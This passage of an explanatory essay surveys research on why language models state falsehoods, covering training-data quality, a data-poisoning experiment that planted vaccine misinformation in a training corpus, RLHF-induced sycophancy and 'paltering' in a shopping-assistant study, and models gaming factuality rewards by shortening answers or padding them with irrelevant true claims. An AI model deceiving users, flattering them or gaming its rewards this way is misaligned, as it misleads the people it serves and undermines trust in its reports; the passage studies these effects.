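which shrinks exponentially as answers get longer. With $e = 0.01$ and 200 tokens, only 13% of answers would be correct. On this view the fault lies in producing text one token at a time, so better training could postpone the problem without removing it.

The formula is correct if its assumptions are, but it assumes that token errors are independent, which poorly describes how models fail. Suppose nine answers in ten concern familiar subjects and contain no wrong tokens, while the tenth concerns an obscure person and has 10% of its tokens wrong. The average error rate per token is still 1%, but 90% of answers are flawless instead of the 13% that independence would imply. Errors cluster where the model lacks information, as the singleton bound would also lead one to expect. Most tokens in an answer serve grammar or repeat what the question already established,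 and only a few specify a name or a date.

Even without independence, the probability of a correct answer declines exponentially with length if the chance of a first error at the next token never drops below some fixed $e > 0$. But this condition need not hold. Once an answer has identified the right person and event, much of the rest may follow, and if the risk of error falls quickly enough, the probability of a correct answer levels off above zero.

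The assumption that an answer cannot recover from an error is even weaker for models that work through intermediate steps. When DeepSeek-R1 counts letters, it produces many more tokens than a bare answer, and its counts are more reliable. If $e$ stayed the same, LeCun's formula would predict less reliable counts. A model can also make a mistake in an intermediate step and correct it before the final answer. Sometimes one false statement instead leads to others that support it. This makes bad answers worse, but it doesn't change the share of answers that contain no error.

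Even if its assumptions hold, the argument rules out a low error rate only for answers of unlimited length. At 200 tokens, reducing $e$ from 0.01 to 0.0001 raises the share of correct answers from 13% to 98%. The formula takes $e$ as an input, so it can't be used to determine whether engineers can get $e$ that low for a given kind of question.

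## Unreliable training text, and what better text changes

Cleaning the training text cannot remove every false answer, because Kalai and colleagues' bound holds even when that text contains no errors. But unchecked text adds a different kind of falsehood. A model's guesses tend to vary between attempts when it lacks a fact, as when DeepSeek-V3 gave three different birthdays. If the training text repeats one falsehood many times, however, the model tends to give the same wrong answer every time, so asking again won't expose the error.

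### Common misconceptions

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) contains 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a mistaken belief, in 38 categories including health, law, finance and politics. One question is what happens if you crack your knuckles a lot, which many people wrongly believe causes arthritis. People answered 94% of the questions truthfully, while the best model answered 58% truthfully.

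The largest models were generally the least truthful, although larger models do better on most language tasks. One would expect this if the false answers came from the training text, since larger models reproduce its patterns more closely, including its misconceptions. Lin and colleagues therefore thought that fine-tuning models for something other than imitating web text was a more promising way to improve truthfulness than making them bigger.

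The 58% doesn't measure how often those models were wrong on ordinary questions, because the test uses questions where imitation is likely to mislead. It also describes models from 2021 and earlier. Current chatbots have had much more fine-tuning, so a high score from one of them would not show that its training text had improved. Base models are a better guide to the effect of the text, and at least small ones still do poorly. Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, trained a model with 1.6 billion weights on web text that a classifier had already filtered for quality. It scored 35.2% on a multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA. That figure is not comparable with the 58%, for which models wrote their own answers.

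### How far frequency decides the answer

The "common token bias" that Wachter and colleagues describe favours the most frequent answer, which can be correct even if most documents are wrong. If four of ten documents answer a question correctly and the other six give six different wrong answers, a model that reproduces these frequencies gives the correct answer a probability of 0.4 and each wrong answer 0.1.

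Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested whether anything beyond such counting favours the truth. He trained small models from scratch on 5,000 mathematical problems, each appearing once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. In one version of the training text, the wrong solutions contained random errors. In another, the wrong solutions to each type of problem all followed the same false rule. He compared the probability each model gave the correct solution with the combined probability it gave every wrong solution his error generator could have produced. A model that only reproduced the frequencies in its training text would give the correct solution exactly half of the total.

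With random errors, the largest of the four models, at 86 million weights, gave the correct solution 59.0% of the time. With a consistent false rule, the correct share ranged from 43.5% to 48.8% across the four sizes, and most of the shortfall from 50% arose because the false solutions were slightly shorter. The models therefore had no preference for the truth over a consistent falsehood. The model preferred the false rule when it was more common. It rated the false solution as more probable in 72% of comparisons when the false rule supplied 60% of the solutions, and in 90% when it supplied 80%.

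The same pattern appeared in ordinary text. Krestnikov made consistent substitutions in Wikipedia paragraphs, such as Japan for France and Tokyo for Paris. Models trained on an even mix of original and altered paragraphs assigned the original a higher probability in only 46% to 49% of comparisons, about chance level.

He repeated the mathematical experiment with models of up to 3 billion weights and got similar results. The models favored the correct version about 55% to 57% of the time when the errors were random, and about 50% of the time when the errors followed a consistent rule. They did favor the truth over one rule that was constructed differently, and he has no explanation backed by measurements for this. The work is a preprint by a single author, its largest models are far smaller than commercial ones, and he makes no claims about products. Still, the results suggest that scattered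 slips in the training text do less damage than errors that many writers share. Popular misconceptions and outdated medical advice are shared errors, and nothing in these experiments suggests that the training objective filters them out.

### Planted falsehoods

People can also add false text to training data on purpose, which researchers call data poisoning. AHRQ PSNet's *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025) summarises a simulated attack in which Alber and colleagues placed false medical information in The Pile, a widely used training collection. The Pile includes reliable medical text from PubMed, a database of biomedical literature. Futurism's *Poison the AI Well* reports that the team generated 150,000 medical articles within 24 hours. With only 2,000 of them, which cost about five US dollars to produce, the team replaced one million of 100 billion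 training tokens with vaccine misinformation. Harmful content in the resulting model's output rose by 4.8%.

One million tokens is 0.001% of the whole collection but a much larger share of its text about vaccines. If text about vaccines made up 0.01% of the collection, the planted articles would account for about a tenth of it. The result is consistent with the idea that frequency matters, but it shows that the relevant frequency is the one within a topic, so a large collection offers little protection on subjects that few of its documents discuss. Overall quality scores can fail to reflect the damage for the same reason, and according to NYU Langone, the medical centre whose researchers ran the study, standard benchmarks did not reveal it.

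The experiment measured the effect of a deliberate attack, not how much false medical text ordinary training collections already contain, and a rise of 4.8% is modest. But accidental falsehoods can be concentrated in the same way, as when dozens of websites copy one mistaken article about a rare disease.

### Can a model learn which sources to trust?

Readers trust an encyclopedia more than an anonymous forum. If a model could learn to do the same by itself, developers would not have to check every document.

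In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) created two artificial sources to see whether this happens. They took facts about 4,000 famous people and replaced most of the names with meaningless aliases. Definitions such as "xyz is Cleopatra" linked the aliases to people, and each definition began with one of two random strings, which served as the names of the sources. The reliable source's definitions agreed with questions and answers elsewhere in the training text, while the unreliable source's definitions contradicted them. For example, if the reliable source identified xyz as Cleopatra, the text gave xyz's occupation as queen.

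The team fine-tuned a model with 2.8 billion weights on this material, then trained it on new definitions from both sources, without questions that could reveal which were correct. Afterwards the model answered questions about the new aliases better when the definition had come from the reliable source. The first round of training had made it learn more from statements with that source's label. The effect was small, and among models of one family it became noticeable only at about a billion weights. In one test, definitions from a source absent from the model's earlier training had more influence than those from the reliable source, which the researchers could not explain.

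They also varied how reliable the better source was. When its definitions were correct for 95% of people, the model absorbed its false definitions more than the other source's true ones. Trusting a source improves accuracy on average but also makes that source's mistakes harder to correct. The model had learned to recognise agreement with the rest of the training text. A source that repeats a widespread misconception will agree with many other documents, so it may look reliable by this measure.

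Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, studied a different problem, the way useless text crowds out useful facts. They trained models on biographies of invented people. One eighth of the text was useful biographies, about people who each appeared 100 times during training. The rest described people from a pool of 100 million, most of whom appeared once or never. These models stored up to 20 times less information about the people in the useful biographies than models trained on those biographies alone. When the researchers put a special marker in front of every useful biography, the loss shrank to a factor of two. When they used the marker and also raised the number of appearances per person to 300, there was no loss.

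In practice the marker could be a web address such as wikipedia.org. The model learns from the text that follows the address that it signals quality, without being told. The result shows that source labels can help a model remember more, which should reduce guessing. But the useless text in this experiment consisted of random facts, not false ones, so the result does not show that labels help a model reject falsehoods.

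### Source labels in realistic training

Gao and colleagues tried source labels on real web text. For the first 90% of pretraining they put each document's web domain in front of it, and for the last 10% they left the domains out so that the model would also work without them. The model with 1.6 billion weights matched the average score of one trained conventionally on 50% more text. On TruthfulQA it scored 38.5%, compared with 35.2% for conventional training on the same amount of text. But conventional training on 50% more text raised the score to 37.8%, and so did selecting better documents. Each figure comes from a single training run, and chance can shift a score by a couple of points on a test of 817 questions.

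The labels worked equally well when the researchers replaced each domain name with a meaningless string. The benefit therefore came from marking which documents belonged together, rather than from anything the name "wikipedia" might convey. Gao and colleagues offer two hypotheses. The model may still have learned which groups were informative, as Allen-Zhu and Li suggest, or the grouping may help it organise what it learns without distinguishing documents by quality.

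Labels also let users influence the output. When the researchers put the address of a trivia website before questions testing common sense, the model got 60.9% right. With the address of 4chan, a forum known for offensive content, it got 53.6%. The same model gave better or worse answers depending on which part of the training text the prompt resembled. However, this result covers only common-sense questions, and a model that imitates a trivia site can only be as accurate as trivia sites are.

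Other experiments make the method look less dependable. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) found that full web addresses let a model trained on 60 billion tokens match one trained conventionally on 100 billion. Labels giving a document's topic or a score for its educational quality made no noticeable difference. This partly conflicts with Gao and colleagues, who found that topic labels worked about as well as domains. It also suggests that marking documents as good or bad may not be enough. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) used artificial languages and found that labels can make a model worse at working out the context from a short prompt. The disadvantage disappeared with longer prompts, but many questions to chatbots are short and name no source.

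These studies mostly report learning speed and average test scores. None counted false statements in freely written answers, so they don't show how much source labels would reduce careless speech.

### Models trained on curated text

A more drastic approach is to leave out most of the web. In November 2022 Meta released Galactica, a model trained mainly on scientific papers, textbooks, encyclopedias and other reference material. It was meant to summarise research, write encyclopedia-style articles and suggest citations. Meta withdrew the public demonstration after three days, when users had shown that it produced false but scholarly-sounding text, including an article on the history of bears in space. Some of these users were trying to elicit nonsense, so their examples don't measure how often the model erred. But they do show that training on scientific text can make a model sound authoritative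 without making it accurate. This is a serious side effect because careless speech depends on apparent authority.

Microsoft took another route with its Phi models. *Textbooks Are All You Need* (Gunasekar and colleagues, 2023) introduced the first, a small programming model trained on filtered code and on textbook-like lessons written by another language model. Later versions extended the approach to general subjects and did well for their size on tests of reasoning, but their developers reported weaker factual knowledge. Microsoft's *Phi-3 Technical Report* (2024) attributes a low score on TriviaQA, a trivia test, to the model's limited capacity for storing facts, and proposes adding a search engine. The *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024) acknowledges that the model sometimes invents a biography when asked "Who is X?" if X is a plausible name.

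This weakness comes partly from small size and partly from the choice of text. Textbooks explain principles and contain few birthdays, local events or minor officials. A developer who selects text for its educational value therefore leaves out many such details, and users will still ask about them. Unless the model declines those questions, removing unreliable text about a subject can replace a learned falsehood with an invented one.

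### Model-written text in later training sets

The web increasingly contains text written by language models, and developers collect some of it to train new ones. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, examined what happens when this repeats. They fine-tuned a small language model on Wikipedia articles, fine-tuned a second model on text generated by the first, and repeated the process. Rare content disappeared first, because each model learned from only a sample of what the previous one could produce, and later models could not learn what the sample missed. Later generations drifted far from the original, and the ninth responded to a prompt about medieval church architecture with a list of jackrabbits with differently coloured tails.

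In that experiment most or all of the original text disappeared after the first generation. When the researchers kept a random 10% of it, the damage was much smaller. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) argue in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* that replacing old data is unrealistic, since new web pages join the old ones. They compared the two situations in experiments with language models and in a simple mathematical case, linear regression, which fits a straight-line relationship to noisy data. If each generation replaces the data, the error after $n$ rounds of fitting is $n$ times the error after one. If the data accumulate, each new batch is a smaller part of the whole, and the error is at most

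$$1 + \frac{1}{4} + \frac{1}{9} + \dots + \frac{1}{n^2} \;<\; \frac{\pi^2}{6} \approx 1.64$$

times the error after one round. After ten rounds, replacement has multiplied the error by 10 and accumulation by no more than about 1.55.

This is a good reply to the prediction that models will inevitably degrade into nonsense, but it is less reassuring about truth. Accumulation keeps the original text but doesn't remove the false statements that models have added. If one popular chatbot gives millions of users the same wrong answer, and some of them publish it, the error enters the next training set in a consistent form. Krestnikov found no preference for the truth over errors of this kind. The early loss of rare content also resembles the gradual narrowing of knowledge that worries Wachter and colleagues, and it can happen well before the output looks broken.

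### What an authoritative corpus would fix

Wachter and colleagues recommend extensive curation to help make models more reliable, but they reject the view that more and better data will solve the problem. The evidence mostly supports them, and it shows more precisely what better data can't fix. If a developer could check every statement in the training text, the model would no longer learn common misconceptions, planted falsehoods or jokes taken for facts. The model's most probable answers would usually be correct on questions that the text answers often, and more of the work to remove falsehoods after training could focus on gaps in the model's knowledge.

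Those gaps could grow, because models need repetition to learn facts and a well-edited reference work avoids it. Allen-Zhu and Li found that each fact had to appear about 1,000 times in training for a model to store as much information as possible. Their earlier experiments showed that the wording also has to vary. Models trained on only one wording of each person's biography could complete the original sentences but could almost never answer questions about the facts in them. A developer would therefore have to paraphrase the checked text many times, probably with another language model, and then check the paraphrases.

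Checking statements for truth also does little to fix the other defects. A library of accurate books by Western philosophers still gives a one-sided account of the self. Textbooks rarely mark where their authors' knowledge ends, so they offer few examples of admitting ignorance. A model trained on accurate papers learns what references look like, but it can still combine real authors and journals into a reference to a paper that doesn't exist. A statement that was correct when someone checked it can become false the following year.

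Wachter and colleagues' conditional claim therefore depends less on the phrase "trained on non-authoritative data" than on "text-prediction engines". Training a model on authoritative data instead would change which falsehoods it produces and probably reduce their number. But a model that always answers would still have to invent something whenever a question went beyond its training data.

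## Fine-tuning on facts and on human approval

Fine-tuning could correct some of the defects left by pretraining, because it can change a model's answers regardless of how often they appeared in the pretraining text. The outcome depends on whether developers train towards example answers, human approval or verified correctness. Each has reduced some defects but made others worse in experiments.

### Teaching a model new facts

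Developers can try to teach a model missing facts by training it on questions with correct answers. They adjust the weights to make those answers more probable, usually with the same loss as in pretraining. *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (Gekhman, Yona and colleagues, 2024) tested how this affects facts that a model could already recall.

The researchers put each question to a Google base model, PaLM 2-S, 170 times with varying examples in the prompt. If every attempt failed, they classed the fact as unknown. For example, when asked where Benedict is located, the model gave answers including Louisiana and New Mexico, but never the reference answer, Hubbard County. The researchers then built training sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts, fine-tuned models on them, and tested those models on questions outside the sets.

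The models learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. When the researchers stopped training at the point of best performance, after five to ten passes through the data, the models had learned few of the unknown facts and these had done almost no harm. After fifty passes the models had learned everything, and they answered fewer test questions correctly. With a half-unknown training set, accuracy fell from 43.0% to 38.8%. A simple formula fitted the results well:

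$$\text{accuracy in \%} \approx 36.9 + 7.3\,k - 8.3\,u .$$

Here $k$ is the share of the training set made up of known facts that the model has learned, and $u$ is the corresponding share for unknown facts. If half the facts in the set are unknown and the model learns all of those, the last term subtracts 4.15 points, close to the observed fall. When all the training facts were unknown, fifty passes reduced accuracy to 55.8% on the questions that the base model had answered most reliably.

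Gekhman and colleagues thought that training a model to give answers it had no basis for taught it to do the same on other questions. They supported this with the finding that training on facts the model didn't know about one kind of relation, such as where places are, also lowered its accuracy on others, such as who founded a company. But the study tested only one model and used only short questions.

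Later work confirmed the effect in other models and questioned the explanation. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, fine-tuned three models from the Qwen and Llama families. Accuracy fell by about 15 points from its peak on facts that the models had reliably recalled. The team then taught a model up to a million false facts about invented places. Accuracy on real places fell by as much as 39 points when the invented names resembled real ones, such as "Bergadena", but by at most 4 when they were random identifiers such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". If the cause were a general habit of guessing, accuracy should have fallen by similar amounts in both cases. The result fits better with interference, in which storing a new fact disturbs the stored facts that most resemble it.

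The effect of unknown facts also depends on the makeup of the training set. Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, tested this with invented people who had four attributes, including university and year of birth. Replacing all the facts about one attribute with unknown ones cut accuracy on that attribute by more than half. Even a few unknown facts did serious damage if the training set contained no known facts of the same type. Adding a few known facts near the end of training repaired much of the damage.

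Kaplan and colleagues reduced this forgetting by keeping a frozen copy of the model from an early stage of fine-tuning and penalising later versions for departing from its output probabilities. The loss of old facts shrank from about 15 points to 2, while the model learned nearly as many new ones. With 15,000 ordinary instruction examples, the method cut the loss from 7.4 points to 1.7. The researchers conclude that learning facts need not cause these hallucinations.

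The evidence supports that conclusion well for the errors they counted, which were wrong answers to questions the model had previously answered correctly. Preventing those errors removes a side effect of fine-tuning, but the model still lacks the knowledge it lacked before, except for the facts it has just learned. The errors that Kalai and colleagues derive from rare facts therefore remain.

### Training on what the model can recall

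Developers can also stop trying to add facts through fine-tuning. The examples teach a model the form of a good answer, but a detailed answer by a well-informed writer may contain claims that the model cannot recall. In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) removed such claims from the examples before training.

Their procedure splits each example answer into separate claims and asks the base model five differently worded questions about each claim, twice each. It keeps a claim if at least two questions produce a matching answer and no more than two produce a contradiction. Another model then rewrites the example without the rejected claims, or replaces it with a refusal if too little remains. The procedure kept about 79% of the claims that depended on knowledge.

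The researchers trained a Qwen model with 4 billion weights on 3,468 original examples and on rewritten versions of them. They then asked for descriptions of 500 varied subjects and biographies of 500 people, and checked the claims automatically against web pages or Wikipedia. The numbers of unsupported claims below are calculated from the researchers' totals and percentages.

| Test and training examples | Refusals | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Share supported |
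|---|---|---|---|---|
| Varied subjects, original | 2 | 8,059 | about 2,460 | 76.6% |
| Varied subjects, rewritten | 55 | 6,157 | about 1,160 | 84.2% |
| Biographies, original | 4 | 5,061 | about 9,000 | 36.0% |
| Biographies, rewritten | 252 | 2,561 | about 2,000 | 56.2% |

For biographies, the method removed more than three-quarters of the unsupported claims, but also about half of the supported ones. The remaining biographies still contained many false statements. Much of the improvement came from the model refusing to answer, and some refusals were plainly unhelpful. On a separate test of 541 instructions, the model declined 30, mostly requests for creative writing.

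A further experiment tested the cause by varying the share of known claims while keeping the number of examples and refusals fixed. On varied subjects, 84.7% of claims were supported when all the retained knowledge claims were known, compared with 78.7% when half were known and 79.0% when none were. Removing only some of the unfamiliar claims may therefore achieve little, although the comparison is imperfect because the answers in the training sets also differed in length.

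### Preferring fact-checked answers

Training a model on example answers doesn't directly teach it what to avoid. Preference training does, by making the better of two answers to the same question more probable relative to the worse one. *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality* (2023) applied this method to Llama 2, an older Meta model, using automatic checks instead of human raters to rank the answers. The checks measured either consistency with outside sources or a language model's confidence. On topics absent from training, the resulting model's claims were correct more often than those of a model trained with RLHF.

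Deleting false statements makes an answer shorter, so in fact-checked pairs the preferred answer is often the shorter one, and a model can satisfy the training objective by writing less. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) therefore used only pairs whose lengths differed by no more than about 10%. In *Style-Debiased DPO* (2026), when the preferred answers followed a short template, ordinary preference training reduced outputs to about 15 words and removed the reasons for the answer. A corrected method produced about 200 words and included the reasons, but some outputs degenerated into repetition.

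A 15-word answer gives a model few chances to make an error, but it may omit a warning that a patient with liver disease needs. Training a model to avoid false statements can therefore lead it to leave out important information, which is also a defect of careless speech.

### How human approval becomes a reward

RLHF also starts with pairs of answers, but people choose between them. As *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes, developers fit a reward model to these choices using a formula from 1952 by Bradley and Terry. The reward model gives each answer a score $r$, and the scores of answers A and B determine the predicted probability that a rater prefers A:

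$$P(\text{A preferred to B}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}} .$$

Developers then train the chatbot to produce answers with high scores, with a penalty for moving too far from the model they started with. If $\pi_0(y)$ is the starting model's probability for an answer $y$, and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty, the ideal result is

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z} ,$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to one. As *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) puts it, training reweights the original model's output in favour of highly rewarded answers.

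A small bias among raters can have a large effect. Suppose the starting model gives a cautious, correct answer 70% of the time and a confident, false one 30% of the time. If raters prefer the false answer in 55% of comparisons, its score is about 0.2 higher than the correct answer's. With $\beta = 0.1$, the formula raises the false answer's probability from 30% to about 76%. If raters had preferred the correct answer by the same margin, its probability would have risen from 70% to about 95%. So human approval can strengthen truth as easily as falsehood, depending on whether raters recognise the truth.

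Wachter and colleagues cite experiments on raters from 2023, in which Hosking and co-authors studied the preference for assertive answers and Sharma and co-authors studied the preference for agreeable ones, known as sycophancy. Wachter and colleagues caution that researchers still need to establish how strong and general these effects are. Raters and reward models also tend to favour longer answers even when quality is equal, according to *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026). This preference pushes a model in the opposite direction from fact-checked pairs and can lead it to add claims that nobody checks.

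### Does approval make models indifferent to truth?

*The Polite Liar* disagrees with Wachter and colleagues about whether RLHF produces the indifference to truth that Frankfurt called bullshit. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tried to measure this indifference in *Machine Bullshit*. In their main experiment, a model acts as a shopping assistant for a user who can see only the prices of three products. The assistant also receives a list of features, which may show that the cheapest product has what the user wants, show that it doesn't, or leave the question open.

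The researchers compared small Llama models before and after RLHF that rewarded immediate user satisfaction. When the list left it unclear whether the product had the desired feature, the share of answers claiming that it did rose from 20.9% to 84.5%. When the list ruled the feature out, the share rose from 11.8% to 67.9%. User satisfaction also rose, and more than 80% of answers received the top rating.

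To see whether the models had lost track of the facts, the team also asked them multiple-choice questions and used the probability of each option as a measure of belief. Their "Bullshit Index" compares these beliefs $p$ with what the model tells the user, $y$, coded as 1 for "true" and 0 for "false":

$$\text{BI} = 1 - |\,\text{correlation}(p, y)\,| .$$

An index near 0 means that a model's claims closely match its beliefs or consistently contradict them, as a liar's would. An index near 1 means that its claims and beliefs are largely unrelated. RLHF raised the index by about 0.285. The multiple-choice probabilities deteriorated less than the claims did, so RLHF mostly changed what the models told users.

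Some of the harm came from literally true statements. The researchers use "paltering" for selecting true facts to mislead, for example by mentioning a fund's strong past returns and leaving out its high risk. Paltering became 57.8% more frequent in the shopping test, and its estimated harm to users' decisions nearly doubled. Wachter and colleagues would call paltering a form of incompleteness, which a detector of false statements would miss.

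These results show that training on human approval can make a model less truthful when the people giving approval can't check its answers. Mittelstadt and colleagues had warned of this in 2023. How large the effect is in commercial chatbots is much less certain. The models tested had 7 or 8 billion weights, and the training reward was based on users' first impressions, before they could find out what they had bought. On a broader set of 2,400 scenarios, the four forms of bullshit the team counted rose by only about 8% to 10%. People also agreed poorly on what counted as bullshit, with agreement scores between 0.03 and 0.18, where 1 is perfect. However, a language model used as a judge matched the majority of raters 70% to 90% of the time.

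More recent evidence shows that preference training does not necessarily reduce accuracy. Becker and colleagues compared public versions of OLMo 3, a freely available model with 7 billion weights, from before and after preference training. The share of claims that were supported fell slightly on varied subjects, from 77.9% to 76.6%, but rose on biographies from 30.7% to 45.7%, as refusals increased from 9 to 200. Preference pairs can come from models as well as people, so this comparison does not directly test human approval, but it does show that the outcome depends on which answers are marked as better in the training pairs.

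### Rewards for verified correctness

A computer can check some answers without relying on human opinion, for example by comparing the result of a math problem with a reference answer or by running a program through a set of tests. Since late 2024, developers have used such checks as rewards to train reasoning models, which write out long intermediate steps before answering.

A common method generates several answers to one question and compares each answer's reward with the group average. If a correct answer gets a reward of 1, a wrong answer gets 0, and two of eight answers are correct, the average is 0.25. Training makes the correct answers more probable because they score 0.75 above the average, and the wrong ones less probable because they score 0.25 below it. Sounding confident or agreeable doesn't increase an answer's reward unless it leads to the correct result.

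Short factual questions also have checkable answers, but rewarding only correct ones encourages guessing. Suppose a model is asked for someone's birthday eight times. It guesses the right date once, gives wrong dates six times, and says "I don't know" once. Training then reinforces the lucky guess and penalizes "I don't know" exactly as much as a wrong date. Developers can change this by giving credit for "I don't know".

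Training on mathematics and code has had mixed effects on factual accuracy. Chen and colleagues tested two reasoning models from early 2025 on six question sets that call for long answers. DeepSeek-R1's hallucination rate was 10 percentage points higher than DeepSeek-V3's, and QwQ-32B's was 13 points higher than Qwen-2.5-32B's. The researchers suspect that reward training had concentrated on logical tasks and neglected facts. *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) likewise found more fabricated statements in models' intermediate steps after training that rewarded only the final answer. Such a reward can reinforce a false step if the final answer happens to be right.

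Intermediate steps help when the answer follows from information the model already has, as in R1's letter counting, but they cannot supply a missing fact. Factual errors do not always rise after training with verified rewards, however. Becker and colleagues found that after this stage, OLMo 3's share of supported claims rose from 76.6% to 78.5% on varied subjects and from 45.7% to 51.8% on biographies. Comparisons between released models also can't isolate the effect of the rewards, because developers often change several things at once.

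The natural remedy is to check facts during training as well. *KnowRL* (2025) breaks the model's reasoning into individual facts and compares them with a knowledge base. Chen and colleagues instead checked the final answer against web search results, and found that models exploited simple rewards. If the reward depends only on the share of claims that are correct, one safe sentence scores as well as fifty correct ones. Rewarding the number of correct claims too lets a model raise its score with true statements that don't address the question. Asked who Leon Wildes was, one version identified him as an immigration attorney, then added many accurate statements about immigration law.

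Their final reward combined three terms:

$$R = \frac{F}{T+1} + \lambda \log(1+F) + \mu\, q ,$$

where $T$ is the number of claims in the answer, $F$ is the number that the checker supports, and $q$ is 1 if another model judges the answer better than one from the original model and 0 otherwise. The numbers $\lambda$ and $\mu$ set the weight of detail and of quality. Training with this reward reduced the hallucination rate by an average of 23.1 percentage points and increased the number of correct facts by 23%, with no loss of helpfulness. A model can therefore become more accurate without retreating into shorter answers.

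But the formula can reward a more detailed answer even when it is less accurate. Suppose an answer contains ten correct claims, and the model adds one correct claim and one false claim. The first term falls by 0.063 and the logarithm rises by 0.087, so the reward increases if $\lambda$ is above about 0.72. The checker also treats web pages as evidence, so it can accept an error that many pages repeat. No term measures whether the answer omits an important view or expresses doubt.

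### Is such a model still a text-prediction engine?

Wachter and colleagues argue that fine-tuning and human feedback "optimize rhetoric over truth". This fairly describes approval from raters who can't check the answers, but not rewards that a program gives only for correct results. If correctness rewards change the system's basic design, their claim about "text-prediction engines" no longer applies to today's reasoning models.

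The design has arguably not changed, because the model still produces its output token by token. Most of its knowledge still comes from pretraining, as Gekhman and colleagues' results suggest. The reweighting formula also ties the trained model to the original, since an answer with zero probability in the original stays at zero, however high its reward. Real models seldom give any answer exactly zero probability, but training can reinforce only answers that the model produces in its own attempts. Rewards also exist only where someone has built a checker, so a question about the causes of the First World War may get an answer shaped mainly by pretraining and human preferences.

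On the other hand, we can infer little about what a system aims to produce from the fact that it produces tokens one at a time. Suppose the training text leads the starting model to give the right answer to a problem 1% of the time and a common wrong answer 99% of the time. With a reward of 1 for the right answer, 0 for the wrong one, and $\beta = 0.1$, the formula raises the right answer's probability to about 99.6%. For such questions, premise 1 of the argument from design, that prediction favours frequent statements over true ones, no longer describes the finished model. Its correct answers are also not accidental in Russell's sense, because training selected them for being correct.

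Correctness rewards are still a technical fix under the definition of design adopted earlier, so the successes of reasoning models count as evidence against the conditional claim. The evidence is strongest in mathematics and code, where checking is easy and exact. Chen and colleagues' results show a large improvement in general factual writing with an imperfect checker. Whether anyone can verify the kind of answer a user wants matters more than the label "text-prediction engine". Currently, no comparable check exists for balance or for the choice of what to leave out.

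## Training models to say they do not know

A model can avoid stating falsehoods, however little it knows, if it declines to answer whenever it would otherwise have to guess. Kalai and colleagues therefore argue that hallucinations are not inevitable. Yet chatbots still guess after extensive fine-tuning. When Kalai and colleagues asked ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek what "PGGB" stands for, the answers were a mathematical term, an investment fund and a shopping scheme, all wrong. They blame the tests that developers use to compare models, because those tests reward guessing.

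### Why tests reward guessing

Developers compare models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a scoring rule. The scoring is usually binary, with one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Abstaining is then never the best choice, because any guess with some chance of being right has an expected score above zero. A model that knows nothing about 365 people's birthdays scores zero if it admits this each time, but if it guesses them all, it can expect to earn about one point and make about 364 false statements.

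Kalai and colleagues surveyed ten benchmarks from influential leaderboards. Nine use binary scoring and give no credit for "I don't know". These include tests of multiple-choice science, competition mathematics and software repair, as well as Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 difficult questions from dozens of subjects. The tenth, WildBench, has a language model grade replies to real users' requests on a ten-point scale. But a reply that fails to help the user gets 3 or 4 points, while a "fair" reply with some hallucinations gets 5 or 6. Some of the other benchmarks also use language models as graders, which sometimes accept long wrong answers.

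Kalai and colleagues chose the ten benchmarks for their influence, as their argument requires, so the ten are not a random sample. Some tests do credit "I don't know". They illustrate the effect with SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost all of them and got more than three-quarters wrong. GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it often abstained, but it ranks below o4-mini on accuracy because it got slightly fewer questions right.

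### Setting a price for errors

Some exams, including older versions of the American SAT, have discouraged guessing by subtracting points for wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues propose doing the same in existing benchmarks and stating the penalty in each question. The instruction sets a confidence target $t$. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs $t/(1-t)$ points. If the model's chance of being right is $c$, the expected score for answering is

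$$c - (1-c)\,\frac{t}{1-t} .$$

This is positive exactly when $c(1-t) > (1-c)t$, which simplifies to $c > t$. So the model does best by answering only when its confidence exceeds the target.

Suppose the target is 0.75 and the model is 60% confident. The penalty is $0.75/0.25 = 3$, so answering has an expected score of $0.6 - 0.4 \times 3 = -0.6$, while abstaining scores 0. Under binary scoring, the same guess would have an expected score of 0.6. The September 2025 version of the paper mistakenly gives the penalty for this target as 2, which would make answering worthwhile at any confidence above about 67%. The peer-reviewed version has the correct figure.

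Kalai and colleagues tested whether a method for reducing hallucinations would score better if questions stated the penalty for a wrong answer. They used SimpleQA and four leading models of late 2025: Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered a question twice and abstained if it judged that its two answers disagreed. Under ordinary scoring, this check reduced errors but also lowered accuracy, so a developer who cared about accuracy would have dropped it. When the question stated the scoring rule, the check raised every model's score at every penalty, including zero. With no penalty, though, the model chose the better of its two answers instead of abstaining.

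All four models abstained more as the stated penalty for errors rose, but not enough. Without the check, they scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, so they would have scored higher by declining every question. Stating the penalty helps only if a model can estimate how likely it is to be wrong.

### Giving "I don't know" a neutral reward

Developers can also penalize errors during training. In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave a model 1 point for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −1 for a wrong answer. They compared this with a binary reward that gave −1 for both "I don't know" and a wrong answer.

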